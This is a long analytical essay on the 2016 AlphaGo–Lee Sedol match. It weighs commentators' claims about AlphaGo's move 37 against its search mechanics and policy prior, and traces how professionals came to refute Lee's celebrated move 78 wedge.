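By then, commentators already had most of the terms they would use to explain the move. DeepMind's own commentaries were the first opportunity to compare those terms with AlphaGo's data at length. Garlock reported that they covered the match and three games that AlphaGo had played against itself shortly beforehand. One of Fan's two expert analysts was Gu Li, who had reportedly laughed in March.

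The commentaries mix several kinds of statement, and some are stronger evidence about AlphaGo than others. Some report what the program preferred. In game five, for example, Lee played a shoulder hit of his own at move 69 to reduce White's area at the bottom, and some commentators felt he had gone in too deep. Fan and colleagues write that AlphaGo would have made the same choice in Black's position. This establishes AlphaGo's preference but not the reason for it.

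Fan also describes a dinner at which Nie Weiping, one of the great figures of Chinese Go, argued that the opening of game five favoured White, as AlphaGo had already judged. Nie mentally removed four White stones and four corresponding Black ones, a traditional way of simplifying a position so that inefficient stones stand out. In the simplified position, Black had one extension that was too narrow and other stones crowded together. Fan points out that this position is not exactly equivalent to the real one, but he accepts the conclusion. Nie's argument is a good reason to believe that White was better, and players can use it in other games. AlphaGo did not remove any stones, though, so the argument does not describe how the program reached its judgment.

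The third kind is praise for a move's effect on the whole board, such as Fan's for AlphaGo's move 40 in game five. He said it "links all the groups together", which is very close to what he had told Metz about move 37. He added that the move had gone beyond the commentators' imagination, but that once they had seen it they all agreed it was right. These explanations tend to arise in this way. The commentators knew which move AlphaGo had played, had reason to trust it, and looked for what was good about it, rather than choosing between it and other moves. A strong player can find connections between almost any central stone and the groups around it, so to explain the choice of a move, the commentators would also have to show that P7 or some other nearby point would not have linked the groups just as well.

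Gu Li and Zhou did not always go that far. *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo* opens its commentary on the third self-play game with a move so strange that Fan assures readers it is not a misprint, much as Redmond had wondered about P10. When Fan asked the two professionals about an unusual exchange earlier in that game, they told him only that it "does not lose anything". This modest, precise answer allows for the possibility that AlphaGo had no strong reason to play the exchange, which calling it brilliant would not.

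Garlock quotes Fan's general conclusion that AlphaGo was "unconstrained by human biases" and had shown great open-mindedness. This is too strong for the version that played Lee, because its policy network was trained on human games. The evidence better supports the claim that its search could depart from human habits when its evaluations were good enough.

### From "creative" to "decisive"

In the 2017 documentary, Lee said that he had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine that calculated probabilities, but that move 37 changed his mind and he decided AlphaGo was surely creative. This is the most quoted judgment of the move, partly because Lee had the most reason to resent it. He contrasted calculation with creativity, but the two may not conflict. AlphaGo did reach the move by calculation, and Lee was describing how the result looked to one of the best players in the world.

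Whether move 37 was creative depends on the definition, as a commenter pointed out in *What was so great about Move 37*, an online discussion of whether AlphaGo's extensive search makes the move less impressive. The commenter thought AlphaGo found the move because search made finding it more likely. Another participant mentioned Lee's "broken ladder" game. A ladder is a long diagonal chase across the board, and starting one that the fleeing stones will escape is a well-known beginner's error. Lee once played out such a ladder on purpose and gained from it. Humans also calculate their way to moves that break the rules they were taught, and people call those players creative without asking how much they calculated.

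In the 2019 exhibition text from Google Arts & Culture, Hassabis noted that anyone can play an original move by playing at random, and argued that a move is creative only if it is also effective. To meet this definition, the shoulder hit has to be both good and rare among strong human players. Game records can settle whether it is rare, and comparison with the alternatives can settle whether it is good. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) gives some support for its being good, reporting that KataGo, a later program, would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move. The definition does not require AlphaGo to have intended anything or to have known that the move was unusual.

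Other parts of the same exhibition text make stronger claims. Fan writes that AlphaGo's decisions are "unencumbered by the tradition, theory, and teaching of human play", and Hassabis describes a final version that learned from scratch. That description fits AlphaGo Zero, which came out in 2017, not the program that played in Seoul. Two years earlier, Fan had described the program more accurately in *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017), which says that it was originally trained on human data, knew the standard corner sequences and usually played them.

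Baker and Fan's essay leaves out move 37 but discusses the same kind of trade. In one example, AlphaGo plays an exchange that makes White more solid and increases Black's own potential. They explain that players usually avoid such exchanges because the loss is definite and the gain uncertain. This is a good account of the case against P10 and of why a professional might reject it quickly. They then credit the value network, which lets AlphaGo "consider all stones on the board at once". This is true in that the network takes the whole board as input, but it doesn't establish whether distant stones mattered for a particular move. Altering those stones and watching the estimate for P10 would test their effect on the network but leave out the search, and only DeepMind could do this with the match version.

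Chris Maddison, who worked on AlphaGo and reported on the match for his university, the University of Toronto, said in *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match* that "computer strategies can be very different from human strategies." He gave move 37 as an example of a choice that went against conventional wisdom. His point doesn't depend on any theory of what AlphaGo understood, and it would be wrong only if strong players regularly chose such moves in similar positions.

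Redmond returned to the game in May 2020 in a live review with Garlock. American Go E-Journal's *LIVE TONIGHT* (2020) advertised the event with a passage from their book on AlphaGo's games, which calls move 37 "the move heard 'round the go world". They write that if AlphaGo were human, the move would have been like announcing a new sheriff in town. This fairly describes the effect on Go players, and the "if" avoids attributing swagger to the program. One viewer of *AlphaGo to Zero* was most persuaded by Redmond's account of the lower-left fight, which Takao had judged in White's favour. Redmond explained that AlphaGo could squeeze White from the centre, so Black's stones there were stronger than they had looked. By that account, a good deal of AlphaGo's advantage came from a part of the board far from the shoulder hit.

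The strongest claims for move 37 are the most recent. In the 2019 exhibition, Hassabis called it the critical move that helped AlphaGo win. In his anniversary essay of March 2026, he calls it "decisive". He writes that the stone proved to be ideally placed for winning the game roughly a hundred moves later, and he describes this as "incredible foresight". He is more reserved about creativity. He says that move 37 was only a glimpse of it, and that true invention would mean coming up with a game as deep as Go.

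The claim that the stone proved useful around move 137 is about Go, and it may well be true. Someone could check it by finding the fight and seeing whether it would have gone differently with the stone one point away or missing. Even if the claim is true, the move was still some way short of decisive. Redmond, An and Regan all described the game as still open after move 37, and in 2016 Hassabis himself dated AlphaGo's confidence to the midway point, nearly 70 moves later.

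The claim of foresight is harder to defend. Silver said the match version searched about 50 moves deep, so a position 100 moves away was far beyond its search. Rollouts did reach the end of the game, but they were very unlikely to pass through the position that actually arose. The value network produced an estimate, not a plan. It could have learned from many thousands of games that a stone like P10 tends to help, without anything in the program representing the particular use Hassabis has in mind. Such general judgment is impressive, and it is probably what strong players mean when they say a stone will come in handy later, but it differs from seeing the winning position in advance.

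Judging move 37 from the end of the game also introduces hindsight bias. AlphaGo chose each later move with the stone at P10 already on the board, and steered towards positions where its existing stones worked well, so some of them were bound to end up in useful places. Making the case for foresight would require picking other early stones without knowing how the game went, then counting how many were also well placed a hundred moves later. If most were, P10 would be one more sign of AlphaGo's general strength. DeepMind could provide better evidence by publishing the principal variation from move 37. If it led towards the later fight, the case for foresight would be much stronger, but if it led elsewhere, AlphaGo was right about the stone for reasons other than the one the essay gives.

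## What did AlphaGo's numbers show about move 37?

Nearly every account of why AlphaGo played move 37 relies on one number, one in ten thousand. This was the policy network's prior for P10, the point of move 37, and it was a forecast of how likely a human was to play there. Such a low prior counts against a move in AlphaGo's search, so it can't explain the choice on its own. The reason must lie in the evaluations the search collected afterwards, and DeepMind has said much less about those.

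### Where the figure came from

Silver described finding the number in an interview with *Wired*, which a blog reprinted as *The mystery behind AlphaGo's Move 37* (2016). He watched the games from a control room with screens showing the state of the hardware, the live commentaries and AlphaGo's running prediction of the result. According to the article, this gave him no more insight into move 37 than anyone else had when it was played. He looked up the calculations after the game, when people were already praising the move.

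Redmond told the American Go E-Journal that his source was "one of the programmers", who may have been Silver. Both accounts could easily come from a single look at the same files, so they don't confirm each other. They also describe the number differently. Redmond called it the "possibility of playing that move", which sounds like AlphaGo's own chance of choosing P10. Silver said it was the chance that a human would play there, and that AlphaGo uses such forecasts to guide which moves it considers. Silver's description fits the published design, in which AlphaGo does not choose its moves at random.

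Redmond gave a more helpful account of what happened next, in which analysis moved P10 from the edge of the search to first choice. Silver said only that AlphaGo "discovered this for itself" through "introspection and analysis", and the article doesn't address whether "introspection" is the right word. The word is misleading, because AlphaGo was examining positions that might follow P10, not its own reasoning.

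The word "edge" can mislead too, because every legal move was available to AlphaGo from the start of its search. The search just took longer to reach P10 than most other moves. Some earlier Go programs used *progressive widening*, which starts with a few likely moves and adds more as the search goes on, but Silver and colleagues state that AlphaGo did not use it.

### How unlikely was the move?

The policy network gave P10, the point AlphaGo chose for move 37, a prior probability of 0.01%. About 325 points were empty, so a player choosing among them at random would have been roughly 30 times more likely to play there. Silver and colleagues published a diagram of priors for an informal game against Fan Hui that showed only values above 0.1%, so a similar diagram for move 37 would have left P10 blank.

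The forecast was about players like those whose games AlphaGo learned from. The published version learned from 160,000 games between strong amateurs, and the weaker player had a head start in 35.4% of them. DeepMind has given less detail about the human games the match version learned from. The figure is therefore weaker evidence about professionals, though *The mystery behind AlphaGo's Move 37* refers to them in explaining it. Professionals know more unusual moves than amateurs but also reject more bad ones, so their true rate of playing move 37 could be higher or lower than the forecast.

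It is also hard to know how accurate such a small probability is. The published network guessed human moves correctly 55% of the time, but that does not show whether moves it rated at one in ten thousand are played that often. AlphaGo also randomly rotated and reflected the board, which can change the network's output. Redmond said "something like" one in ten thousand, and the figure is best treated as a rough order of magnitude.

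Moves this unlikely are much more common as a group than individually. Suppose 100 of the 325 available moves each had a prior of one in ten thousand. Their combined probability would be 1%, so a human would play one about once every hundred turns, or roughly once a game. Most would be forgotten mistakes. AlphaGo's move was different because a very strong player chose it after a long search.

How exceptional that was depends on how often AlphaGo's other moves had priors this low. Silver looked up move 37 because it had already drawn attention. The priors of moves 13 and 15, which had also puzzled people, would be a useful comparison.

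### How the search could reach it

The formula from the 2016 paper, which adds a bonus based on the prior to each move's average evaluation, gives a rough idea of how long P10 had to wait. Assume that the constant *c* is 5, as in the published version, and that P10 has a prior of 0.0001. Assume also that one leading move has a prior of 0.3 and has received almost all of the *N* simulations so far. The bonuses are then approximately

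leading move: 5 × 0.3 × √N / N = 1.5 / √N

P10: 5 × 0.0001 × √N = 0.0005 × √N

The leading move's bonus shrinks as the search goes on and P10's grows. If P10's average starts a distance *d* behind the leader's, the search first tries P10 when

0.0005 × √N > d + 1.5 / √N

The starting average of an untried move is unknown, so *d* is a guess. A gap of 0.02 equals one percentage point of win rate.

| Gap *d* | Gap in win rate | Simulations before the first try | Time at 60,000 a second |
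|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 3,000 | 0.05 seconds |
| 0.02 | 1 point | 6,000 | 0.1 seconds |
| 0.1 | 5 points | 46,000 | 0.8 seconds |
| 0.2 | 10 points | 166,000 | 2.8 seconds |

The last column uses a speed of 60,000 positions a second, which DeepMind has given for AlphaGo, though perhaps not for the match version. The British Go Association reports that Hassabis said 10,000 after game three, and Silver later said 100,000. Even at 10,000 a second, the search would have first tried P10 within five seconds if the move started 0.1 behind. AlphaGo often spent a minute or more on a move, so the low prior would not have kept the search from trying P10 at least once.

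One try is unreliable, though, because it includes only a single rollout. Suppose the leading move's average is 0.1 and the value network also gives P10 0.1. With the value network and the rollout weighted equally, a won rollout gives P10 an average of 0.55, and the search returns to it immediately. A lost rollout gives it −0.45. P10's bonus has also halved after one visit, so the search would not try it again until about 4.9 million simulations had passed, which would take 81 seconds at 60,000 a second. With the published settings, then, AlphaGo might have missed the move through bad luck in one simulated game. DeepMind's tuning gave rollouts less weight over time, which would reduce the effect of an unlucky result.

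Running many simulations at once also complicates the calculation. The published program used 40 search threads, and each temporarily recorded three imaginary losses for the moves it was exploring, to steer the other threads toward different moves. If all 40 were exploring the leading move, these losses would lower its average. In the second row of the table, the search would then try P10 after about 3,000 simulations instead of 6,000. But the 46,000 in the third row would barely change.

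The softmax temperature of 0.67, which adjusts the priors, makes a much larger difference. If 0.67 is an exponent on the probability, as the paper's notation suggests, it raises a prior of one in 10,000 to about one in 480 before AlphaGo rescales the probabilities. The search would then first try P10 after a few hundred simulations, or perhaps about a thousand.

Under the usual convention for temperatures, a prior of one in 10,000 would become about one in a million. AlphaGo would then probably need millions of simulations before it tried a move that started 0.02 behind. For a move that started 0.1 behind, it would need at least ten million, more than it is likely to have run in a minute or so. This makes the exponent reading more plausible, since AlphaGo did find the move. But the match version's settings are unpublished, so *c* may have been different too. The programmer may also have read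 out a prior that AlphaGo had already adjusted, though Silver described it as a forecast of human play, which suggests it was the raw number.

### From first try to first choice

AlphaGo played the move with the most visits, so P10 must have received more than any alternative. If P10 had only matched the average evaluation of a move with a prior of 0.3, the formula would have given the other move about 3,000 times as many visits. P10 must therefore have scored higher on average in the search than the moves humans were more likely to play. This holds for any positive value of *c*, because the formula favours the move with the higher prior when two averages are equal.

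P10 could have quickly overtaken the leading move in visits. Suppose the search first tries P10 after 6,000 simulations, and its average value settles 0.05 above the leader's. Nearly every simulation then goes to P10, and it takes the lead after about 12,000 simulations in total. If its advantage were 0.01, it would take the lead after about 90,000, which is 1.5 seconds of search at 60,000 simulations per second.

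The advantage at the end of the search could have been smaller still. If four million simulations were split almost evenly between P10 and the other move, the formula implies that their averages differed by about 0.0015, or less than a tenth of a percentage point of win rate. If the other move received just 40,000 of the four million, the difference would be about 0.075, or nearly four percentage points. AlphaGo would play P10 in both cases, but the two moves would be nearly equal in the first and P10 would be clearly better in the second. The visit counts that would show which case is closer to the truth have not been published.

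### AlphaGo's win rate at move 37

No figure for AlphaGo's win rate at move 37 has been found. The most likely source is the game-two section of the September 2016 commentaries, since the game-five section gives several win rates.

The surrounding evidence suggests that the position was fairly even. Hassabis said after the game that AlphaGo's confidence grew in the second half, which came long after move 37. Garlock quotes a remark from the commentaries that AlphaGo's data clearly show a preference for White. AlphaGo had Black in game two, so its estimated chance of winning may well have started slightly below 50%.

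Even an exact figure would reveal only a limited amount about the move, because AlphaGo's win rate before it moves already assumes that it will play its best candidate. Playing P10 would therefore not normally raise the estimate. The rate would jump if the search discovered the move late, or if Lee replied with a weaker move than AlphaGo had predicted.

In game five, AlphaGo's estimated win rate rose after a poor move by Lee. He retreated at move 79 to make his group safer, and AlphaGo's win rate climbed to 76% when it played move 80. Fan and colleagues thought this retreat might be the move Lee regretted most in the whole match. If AlphaGo's estimate did rise between moves 37 and 39, Lee's push at P11 could similarly have been the cause.

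### Common claims about AlphaGo's reasons

AlphaGo's prior put the chance that a strong human player would choose P10 at one in ten thousand, and AlphaGo used that forecast in its search. Two accounts claim more than the prior supports. *The mystery behind AlphaGo's Move 37* says AlphaGo knew the move would make no sense to the people watching and played it anyway. The British Go Association goes further, saying AlphaGo thought the move was good but that it "would never be played by a human player".

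Nothing in AlphaGo's published search takes the audience's surprise into account, although "played it anyway" also suggests that it does. The forecast affected only how soon and how often the search tried P10. It did not predict what people would think of the move, since players often admire moves they would not have found.

The policy network's low prior for P10 was a forecast of human play, not a judgement of the move's quality. Another common explanation misreads it as advice against P10 that the value network overruled. That explanation may also give the value network too much credit, because AlphaGo's averages included rollouts as well. In Silver and colleagues' tests, a version that judged positions by rollouts alone won 61% of its games against one that used only the value network. The value network may have counted for more in the match version, but without separate averages for move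 37, nobody can tell whether both methods favoured P10.

The averages also came from positions further down the tree. The value network might have rated P10 highly from the start, or the rating might have risen only as the search worked through White's replies. Either way, the search evaluated P10 highly enough to outweigh its low prior. If DeepMind published the value network's pre-search estimate for P10, we could tell how much the search changed the evaluation.

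AlphaGo compares moves by their expected results and has no measure of brilliance, so it could not have judged the move brilliant, as some people say it did. P10 almost certainly had the highest average of the moves it had searched heavily. *The mystery behind AlphaGo's Move 37* says that AlphaGo came to realise the move would likely prove quite successful, but several other moves might have had almost the same estimate. People call a move brilliant partly because it is hard to find, and the prior supports saying that about P10, but it doesn't show how much stronger P10 was than an ordinary move. If the estimate for Redmond's more normal P7 was half a percentage point lower, for example, then by AlphaGo's figures P10 was only slightly better than a conventional move.

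## How did commentators judge move 78, and did the move work?

Commentators admired move 78 at first and doubted it later, the reverse of their reaction to move 37. On the day of the game, professionals called Lee's wedge brilliant, and one reportedly called it divine. Within about a day, several had concluded that it should have failed. AlphaGo answered at K10 and Lee's surrounded stones escaped, but an answer at L10 would probably have kept them trapped.

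### Praise on the day

A participant in apetresc's thread noted that Redmond had read AlphaGo's move 77 as an attempt to simplify the position and had not anticipated Lee's wedge, move 78. At the press conference, Redmond said that the move had surprised him and would surprise most players. He also described it as part of a whole sequence that showed Lee's strength (Lee and Park, 2017, *'I'll never exchange this win for anything in the world'*).

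American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016) quotes him calling the move "really brilliant" and saying it "enabled him to win". The second remark describes what happened in the game, so it holds even if the wedge had a flaw. AlphaGo's position was strong for the first half of the game but collapsed after move 78.

The next day Redmond explained to Garlock how Lee had come to need such a move. He compared Lee's plan with the style of Honinbo Shuwa, a 19th-century Japanese master of *amashi*. A player using amashi takes territory early, lets the opponent build a large framework, and then invades or reduces it. Redmond said Lee had been trying this since game two and that it had finally worked. The plan depends heavily on the late invasion, and in game four Lee had to break into AlphaGo's centre.

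English-speaking players heard second-hand that Gu Li had called the wedge "divine". A participant in apetresc's thread wrote that someone at the press conference had mentioned Gu calling it a divine move "or so". The participant doubted that Gu would have said this if the wedge failed against the best reply, but Gu may not have considered that reply. Another participant linked to the parts of Gu's and Ke Jie's streams about the wedge, and said that neither discussed L10 there. There was also a rumour that both had found variations favourable to Lee, but nobody in the thread could provide the moves.

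The Korean commentator Song Taegon said that Lee seemed to read AlphaGo better than before, and he expected a much closer fifth game. According to a participant in the thread, commentators on BadukTV, a Korean Go channel, remarked more than once that Lee was playing differently from how he would play against a human professional. These comments suggest that Lee chose the wedge because he knew what would trouble AlphaGo. But an unsound move could also have troubled AlphaGo, so this explanation doesn't settle whether the wedge was sound.

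### How professionals changed their minds

During the game, Kim Myungwan and Lee Hajin could not find a way on the American Go Association's stream to make the wedge work if Black answered correctly, and Kim found no continuation for White after L10. Zhang Dongyue, a Chinese 5-dan professional, looked for one in a video analysis after the game and did not find one either.

The participant who compared the commentaries said the Korean stream did not cover L10. Much of the early disagreement may therefore have come from which replies people examined, since the wedge broke open a large territory after AlphaGo's actual answer but ran into trouble at once after L10.

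An Younggil publicly changed his opinion of the wedge. In his article for Go Game Guru, he called it "a brilliant move which seemed to provoke a strange miscalculation" by AlphaGo. He said he had not seen L10 while watching. Then, in the comments under the article, he posted a variation beginning with L10 that he believed was Black's strongest response. Kim had gone through the same variation on the American stream and judged that it was not good enough for White.

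Some amateurs in apetresc's thread found it odd that An had missed L10, because the move is an atari, a direct threat to capture. Beginners play atari almost by reflex. One participant wondered whether An had noticed L10 and dismissed it. A player with Black also has to see that the surrounding stones hold together over the next several moves, which is much harder than thinking of L10.

Cho Hyeyeon, who had commentated on game three, wrote on Facebook that the wedge "didn't work even though several bad ajis were combined". Redmond had changed his mind by Monday 14 March. Garlock reported that, after reviewing the game carefully, Redmond was convinced that the move "didn't actually work". A forum participant noticed that Redmond's 15-minute video summary left out Black's strongest line after L10. Someone who had seen only the video could easily have thought the wedge worked.

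These verdicts are not all independent. Redmond had already discussed the game with the AlphaGo team, and Cho may have read other people's analysis before she posted. Kim's is probably the most useful, because he reached it during the game and without access to DeepMind's people. Zhang's is also useful, because he was trying to find something for White and could not.

### Why L10 is stronger than K10

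White's wedge at L11, between Black's stones at K11 and M11, had only two liberties (empty points next to it along the lines), L12 above and L10 below. AlphaGo's stone at K10 supported K11 from below but left both points open, so White could still extend either way.

Black L10 would have put the wedge in atari, connected to the Black stone at L9, and blocked the most direct way out. White could save the wedge by extending up to L12, but that leads back into the area White is trying to escape. In An's variation, White leaves the wedge in atari and attacks weak points in Black's line. The moves below are numbered as they would have been in the game.

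| Move | Point | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Black 79 | L10 | Puts the wedge in atari |
| White 80 | J11 | Attacks the Black stone at K11 from its other side |
| Black 81 | J10 | Stops J11 from joining up with White's stone at J9 |
| White 82 | G11 | Puts the two Black stones at F11 and F12 in atari |
| Black 83 | F10 | Saves them by connecting them to E10 |
| White 84 | K12 | Puts K11 in atari |
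| Black 85 | G10 | Gives up K11 and completes a solid row from E10 to J10 |

The participant who posted An's diagram marked G10 as the critical move because it protects Black against a cut at H14. A White stone at H14 would put two more Black stones in atari, at G13 and G14. Cho was presumably thinking of weaknesses like this cut when she wrote about combining bad aji. Black also had a loose stone at K11 and two stones short of liberties at F11 and F12. None of these weaknesses was enough on its own for White to break out, and White played the wedge to try to use them all at once.

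In the variation, White next captures K11 by playing K10. Black plays K9, which puts the capturing stone in atari, and White connects M10 to the stones beside it. Black then plays L15, above White's central stones, White extends to J8, and Black plays L7 in the open area below. White has made some progress, but An and Kim did not think it was enough.

One amateur in the thread, a 3-dan, showed what can happen if Black misses G10. In his version, White cuts at H14 early and Black answers at H13, but the position otherwise matches the one in the table after move 84. If Black then captures the wedge with L12, White plays J14 and H12, and the amateur judged that Black fails. If Black plays H11 instead, White captures K11 and later gets to play G10, which breaks the row and lets White fight a ko to escape. After watching Zhang's video, the amateur realised he had overlooked G10 for Black. He added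 it to his post and described White as still in a hard battle. He also thought White might do better without the early exchange at H14 and H13.

G10 appears both in An's variation and in the correction that followed Zhang's video, which is some evidence that the refutation does not depend on one person's reading. But a diagram shows only one of the attempts White could make, and a refutation has to answer them all. The professionals base their case on having looked for a better attempt by White and found none. The later program KataGo also keeps Black comfortably ahead, according to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020).

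L10 may not have been the only good answer. A 4-kyu amateur, a far weaker player than any of the commentators, had considered K12 acceptable while watching the broadcast. In his main line, White breaks through at L10 and Black plays L12. Black then has a row of stones from K12 to N12 between the escaping White stones and the White stone at K13. He also tried letting White play at L12 first. He thought both lines looked far better than what AlphaGo had played and asked what he was missing, but nobody in the thread explained. His judgment counts for much less than Kim's, but it raises the possibility that K10 was an unusually poor reply and not merely the second-best one.

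### What White's supporters could offer

In the thread's opening post, apetresc asked whether White could do better than a ko after L10. Apetresc thought Lee, as White, was unlikely to win the ko because Black had plenty of ko threats (moves that White would have to answer) around N8.

Another participant, posting as Kirby, copied a different idea into the thread from a website's analysis. After L10, White cuts at H14 immediately instead of trying to break out through the line below. Black answers at H13, White extends to J14, and Black plays H12. White then makes a series of forcing moves at the top, beginning with G17, before turning to N7 in the lower part of the board. By the website's estimate, White takes about ten points away from Black at the top without losing the initiative and gains about 15 on the right. The result would be somewhat difficult for Lee, but close enough for the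 game to continue.

This line is more interesting than the ko because An's variation does not address it. An showed how Black stops the breakout, but here White settles for profit elsewhere. Kirby preferred this line to An's variation for White and would have been content to split the top, take territory on the right and be patient. Even if the estimate is accurate, it does not make the wedge a winning move. Lee would still have had the harder game, according to the website.

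People who argued about whether the wedge "worked" could therefore mean different things. According to the professionals who examined L10, it could not force the central stones out. But it may have kept White in the game, which would matter a great deal to a player about to lose. To find out, a strong player or program would have to play the trade out to the end several times, improving both sides' moves, and count the score. Kirby admitted the position was too complicated for him to know whether the estimate was right.

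The wedge may also have been the right idea played at the wrong time. One participant had heard from Lee Hajin that it works if White plays it before a cut that Lee Sedol had already made. The participant had not had time to find the sequence and asked whether anyone else had. If the report is accurate, AlphaGo was already in danger before move 78, and Lee Sedol had missed a sound version of the wedge. Another participant argued that Lee Sedol's well-timed earlier moves had set up the wedge, and Redmond had praised the whole sequence, but in Lee Hajin's version one of the preparatory moves spoiled it.

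### Can a move be the best available and still fail?

Reporters asked Lee about move 78 at the press conference, and Kirby posted his answer in Korean with an English translation. Lee said he had expected it to be easier and had found it so hard that he thought he might lose again. (In Kirby's translation, he expected to "gain profit" more easily, but the Korean more naturally means that he expected a tactical way through to appear.) Lee added that there was no move besides 78. He had looked for another and could not find one, so all the praise bewildered him.

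Lee said he was running out of options and played the only move he could find. He did not say that he had read the wedge out to a win. His account also doesn't fit well with the theory that he chose the wedge to exploit AlphaGo. In *Lee scores first victory against AlphaGo* (Janjevic, 2016), Lee does name two weaknesses of the program: it had more difficulty with Black, and it responded badly to an unexpected move. But he was speaking after the game, and he may have learned of the second weakness from AlphaGo's reply to move 78.

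Forum participants had trouble reconciling Lee's account with the refutation. One asked on the first day whether the wedge was "god-like or brilliant bluff". Another, Solomon, first compared the move to a *hamete*, a trick play that gains if the opponent goes wrong and loses if he answers correctly. He then called it divine and the strongest bluff. A few minutes later he withdrew the comparison as disrespectful to Lee. He reasoned that someone who plays a hamete early in the game is not looking for the best move, whereas Lee was, and the best move Lee could find happened to be the most complicated one. Solomon still maintained that L10 was stronger than K10.

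Solomon was right that the two judgments are compatible. Since ties were impossible, one side was already winning with perfect play before move 78. If that side was AlphaGo, every move Lee could make had a refutation, including the best one, so a refutation of the wedge does not show that Lee should have played something else. Kirby said he would have found it more satisfying if the wedge had no refutation, but that AlphaGo must then have made a mistake earlier in the game. Anyone who thinks the wedge was sound ought to be able to find that mistake.

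In a lost position, every move loses to perfect play, so the "best" move depends on how the moves are ranked. They can be ranked by how many points they lose by or by how likely the opponent is to go wrong. As an invented example, suppose one move loses by three points and is easy to answer, so the opponent errs one time in 20. A second move loses by 25 points against the right answer, but the opponent misses that answer one time in three. The second move offers a better chance of winning, although the first is better for keeping the score close. Lee had already lost the match and had nothing to gain from a narrow defeat.

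The second ranking also depends on the opponent. Lee's wedge might have been a poor practical choice against a human professional who played L10 by instinct. That player would still have had to find G10, but with time to think again at every move, and Kim worked out the variation during a live broadcast. However, An, an 8-dan professional, admitted to not seeing L10 at all while watching the game, which suggests the wedge could have worked against a human too. These examples don't measure how hard the moves were to find, but a test could. A few dozen professionals who don't know the game could play the position against a strong opponent as White, with a minute for each move. If many of them failed, the wedge was a good practical chance against anyone, but if nearly all of them succeeded, Lee was fortunate in his opponent.

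It is less certain that move 78 was the best move available, although Solomon thought everyone agreed that it was. The main evidence is that Lee looked for an alternative and found none. He was one of the strongest players in the world at this kind of fighting, so his failure to find one is significant. But he was playing against the clock and could have overlooked a move. The commentators mostly analyzed the replies to move 78 and wrote much less about Lee's other options, which matter at least as much in judging whether it was the best choice.

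Participants also disagreed somewhat about how original the wedge was. One called it an ordinary, basic *tesuji* (a skilful tactical move of a recognised type) and thought AlphaGo should have seen it. Another, a 3-dan amateur, replied that it was far less ordinary with a Black stone already at M11, because its success depended on how the fight around K11 combined with another fight outside. Both may be right, since players learn to consider a wedge whenever two enemy stones have a gap between them, but here the gap looked closed.

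### How Lee described the move later

When he retired in November 2019, Lee said that he had won because of a bug in AlphaGo. Neowin's *One of the biggest Go players retires* quotes him saying that white 78 was "not a move that should be countered straightforwardly". He compared AlphaGo's collapse with the losses of Fine Art, a Chinese program that humans could hardly beat even with a two-stone head start. When Fine Art does lose, he said, it loses in a strange way because of a bug. Jiji Press' *韓国のトップ囲碁棋士、AIを「打ち負かすのは不可能」として引退決断* gives a similar account and describes the move as "tricky play".

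In English, Lee's sentence about countering the move straightforwardly seems to advise AlphaGo against a direct answer, which is puzzling because L10 is about as direct as an answer can be. The problem may be the translation. The Korean phrase *안 되다* can mean that something must not be done or that it does not work. If Lee used it, he may have meant that the wedge fails when the opponent answers it properly, which would agree with the refutation and with his calling AlphaGo's reply a bug. Without his exact words in Korean, this is only a plausible reading.

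Calling the reply a bug slightly undervalues both the move and the program. A bug normally means that a program did something its designers had not intended, such as miscounting liberties. A program can also misjudge a hard position while working as designed. Lee was not in a position to know which had happened, and he based his comparison with Fine Art on the two programs losing in a similar style.

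Lee was even more self-deprecating on a Korean television show the following year. He said he thought he had won one game because luck was on his side, Kim Seul-gi reports in *Lee Sedol*. In a 2024 interview, he said he had felt exhausted after the third defeat but then more at ease, and thought he had saved face by winning the fourth game, according to Asia Economy's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall*. That ease could help explain why he was willing to stake the game on one complicated fight, though he did not make the connection himself.

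By the tenth anniversary, Lee was talking more about his mistakes before the match. In *알파고로 흔들린 바둑인생... 결국 답은 나만의 생각과 실력*, an interview with 연 (2026), he said it was a great honour to have been the first to play such a match and that he would accept again. He regretted having known too little about AI and prepared too little, and thought a lot might have gone differently with better preparation.

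Lee's emphasis changed over the decade, from having no other move to a bug in AlphaGo and then to luck, but his remarks are fairly consistent about the move itself. He said in 2016 that he had found nothing else, and in 2019 that AlphaGo had answered badly. Both can be true even if the wedge was incorrect. The 2016 statement is better evidence of how he chose the move, because he made it on the day of the game, before professionals had published their refutations and before he had heard ten years of stories about it.

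### Why people still call it the divine move

The praise for move 78 spread more widely than the refutation. The world's media heard Redmond's compliment and Gu Li's reported one at the press conference. WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016) reported the same day that the move had impressed the human commentators and thrown off the AI. The refutation appeared in the comments under An's article, on Cho's Facebook page, in a forum thread, and in one sentence of Garlock's account of a walk around Seoul. It is also harder to understand than the story that a human found a brilliant move and beat the machine, because following it takes a board and some patience.

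The label is hard to refute, too, because "divine move" (*신의 한 수* in Korean) is also an everyday expression for an inspired decision, and people judge decisions partly by how they turn out. By that standard, move 78 qualifies because Lee won. A Go player may instead take the phrase to mean that the move works against any reply, as the forum participant did with Gu Li's remark. AI Sensei calls the move the "Hand of God" in the same short introduction that reports KataGo staying comfortably ahead, which is consistent if the phrase is now just the move's name.

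Lee's retirement match in December 2019 added to the story of move 78. He played HanDol, a program made by the South Korean company NHN, with a two-stone head start. MyDaily (2019) reports that Lee was in trouble in the first game until his move 78, after which HanDol began to play strangely. It soon lost three stones, and Lee won after 92 moves. Kim Mansoo, an 8-dan professional commentating at the venue, exclaimed that HanDol was ruined. A photo caption in the report described Lee as searching for his "divine move".

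The matching move number was a coincidence. One assessment in the same report was that HanDol had misread a ladder, a long chase across the board. NHN had also said that the program had trained only on even games and had never played one with a head start. Neither explanation applies to AlphaGo's reply in game four, which was an even game and involved a different kind of fight. Both games do fit the broad pattern Lee had described a month earlier, in which a very strong program loses suddenly and strangely.

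The label was still in use in Korea ten years after the match. In September 2026, the reporter 장 (2026), in *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다*, wrote of the "divine move" that had struck at AI's weak point, and called it a symbolic scene of the AI era. The descriptions are the reporter's own, in an article about a public conversation in which Lee was asked to look back. Lee wanted to advise his 2016 self to prepare and be ready.

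## What did AlphaGo register between moves 78 and 87?

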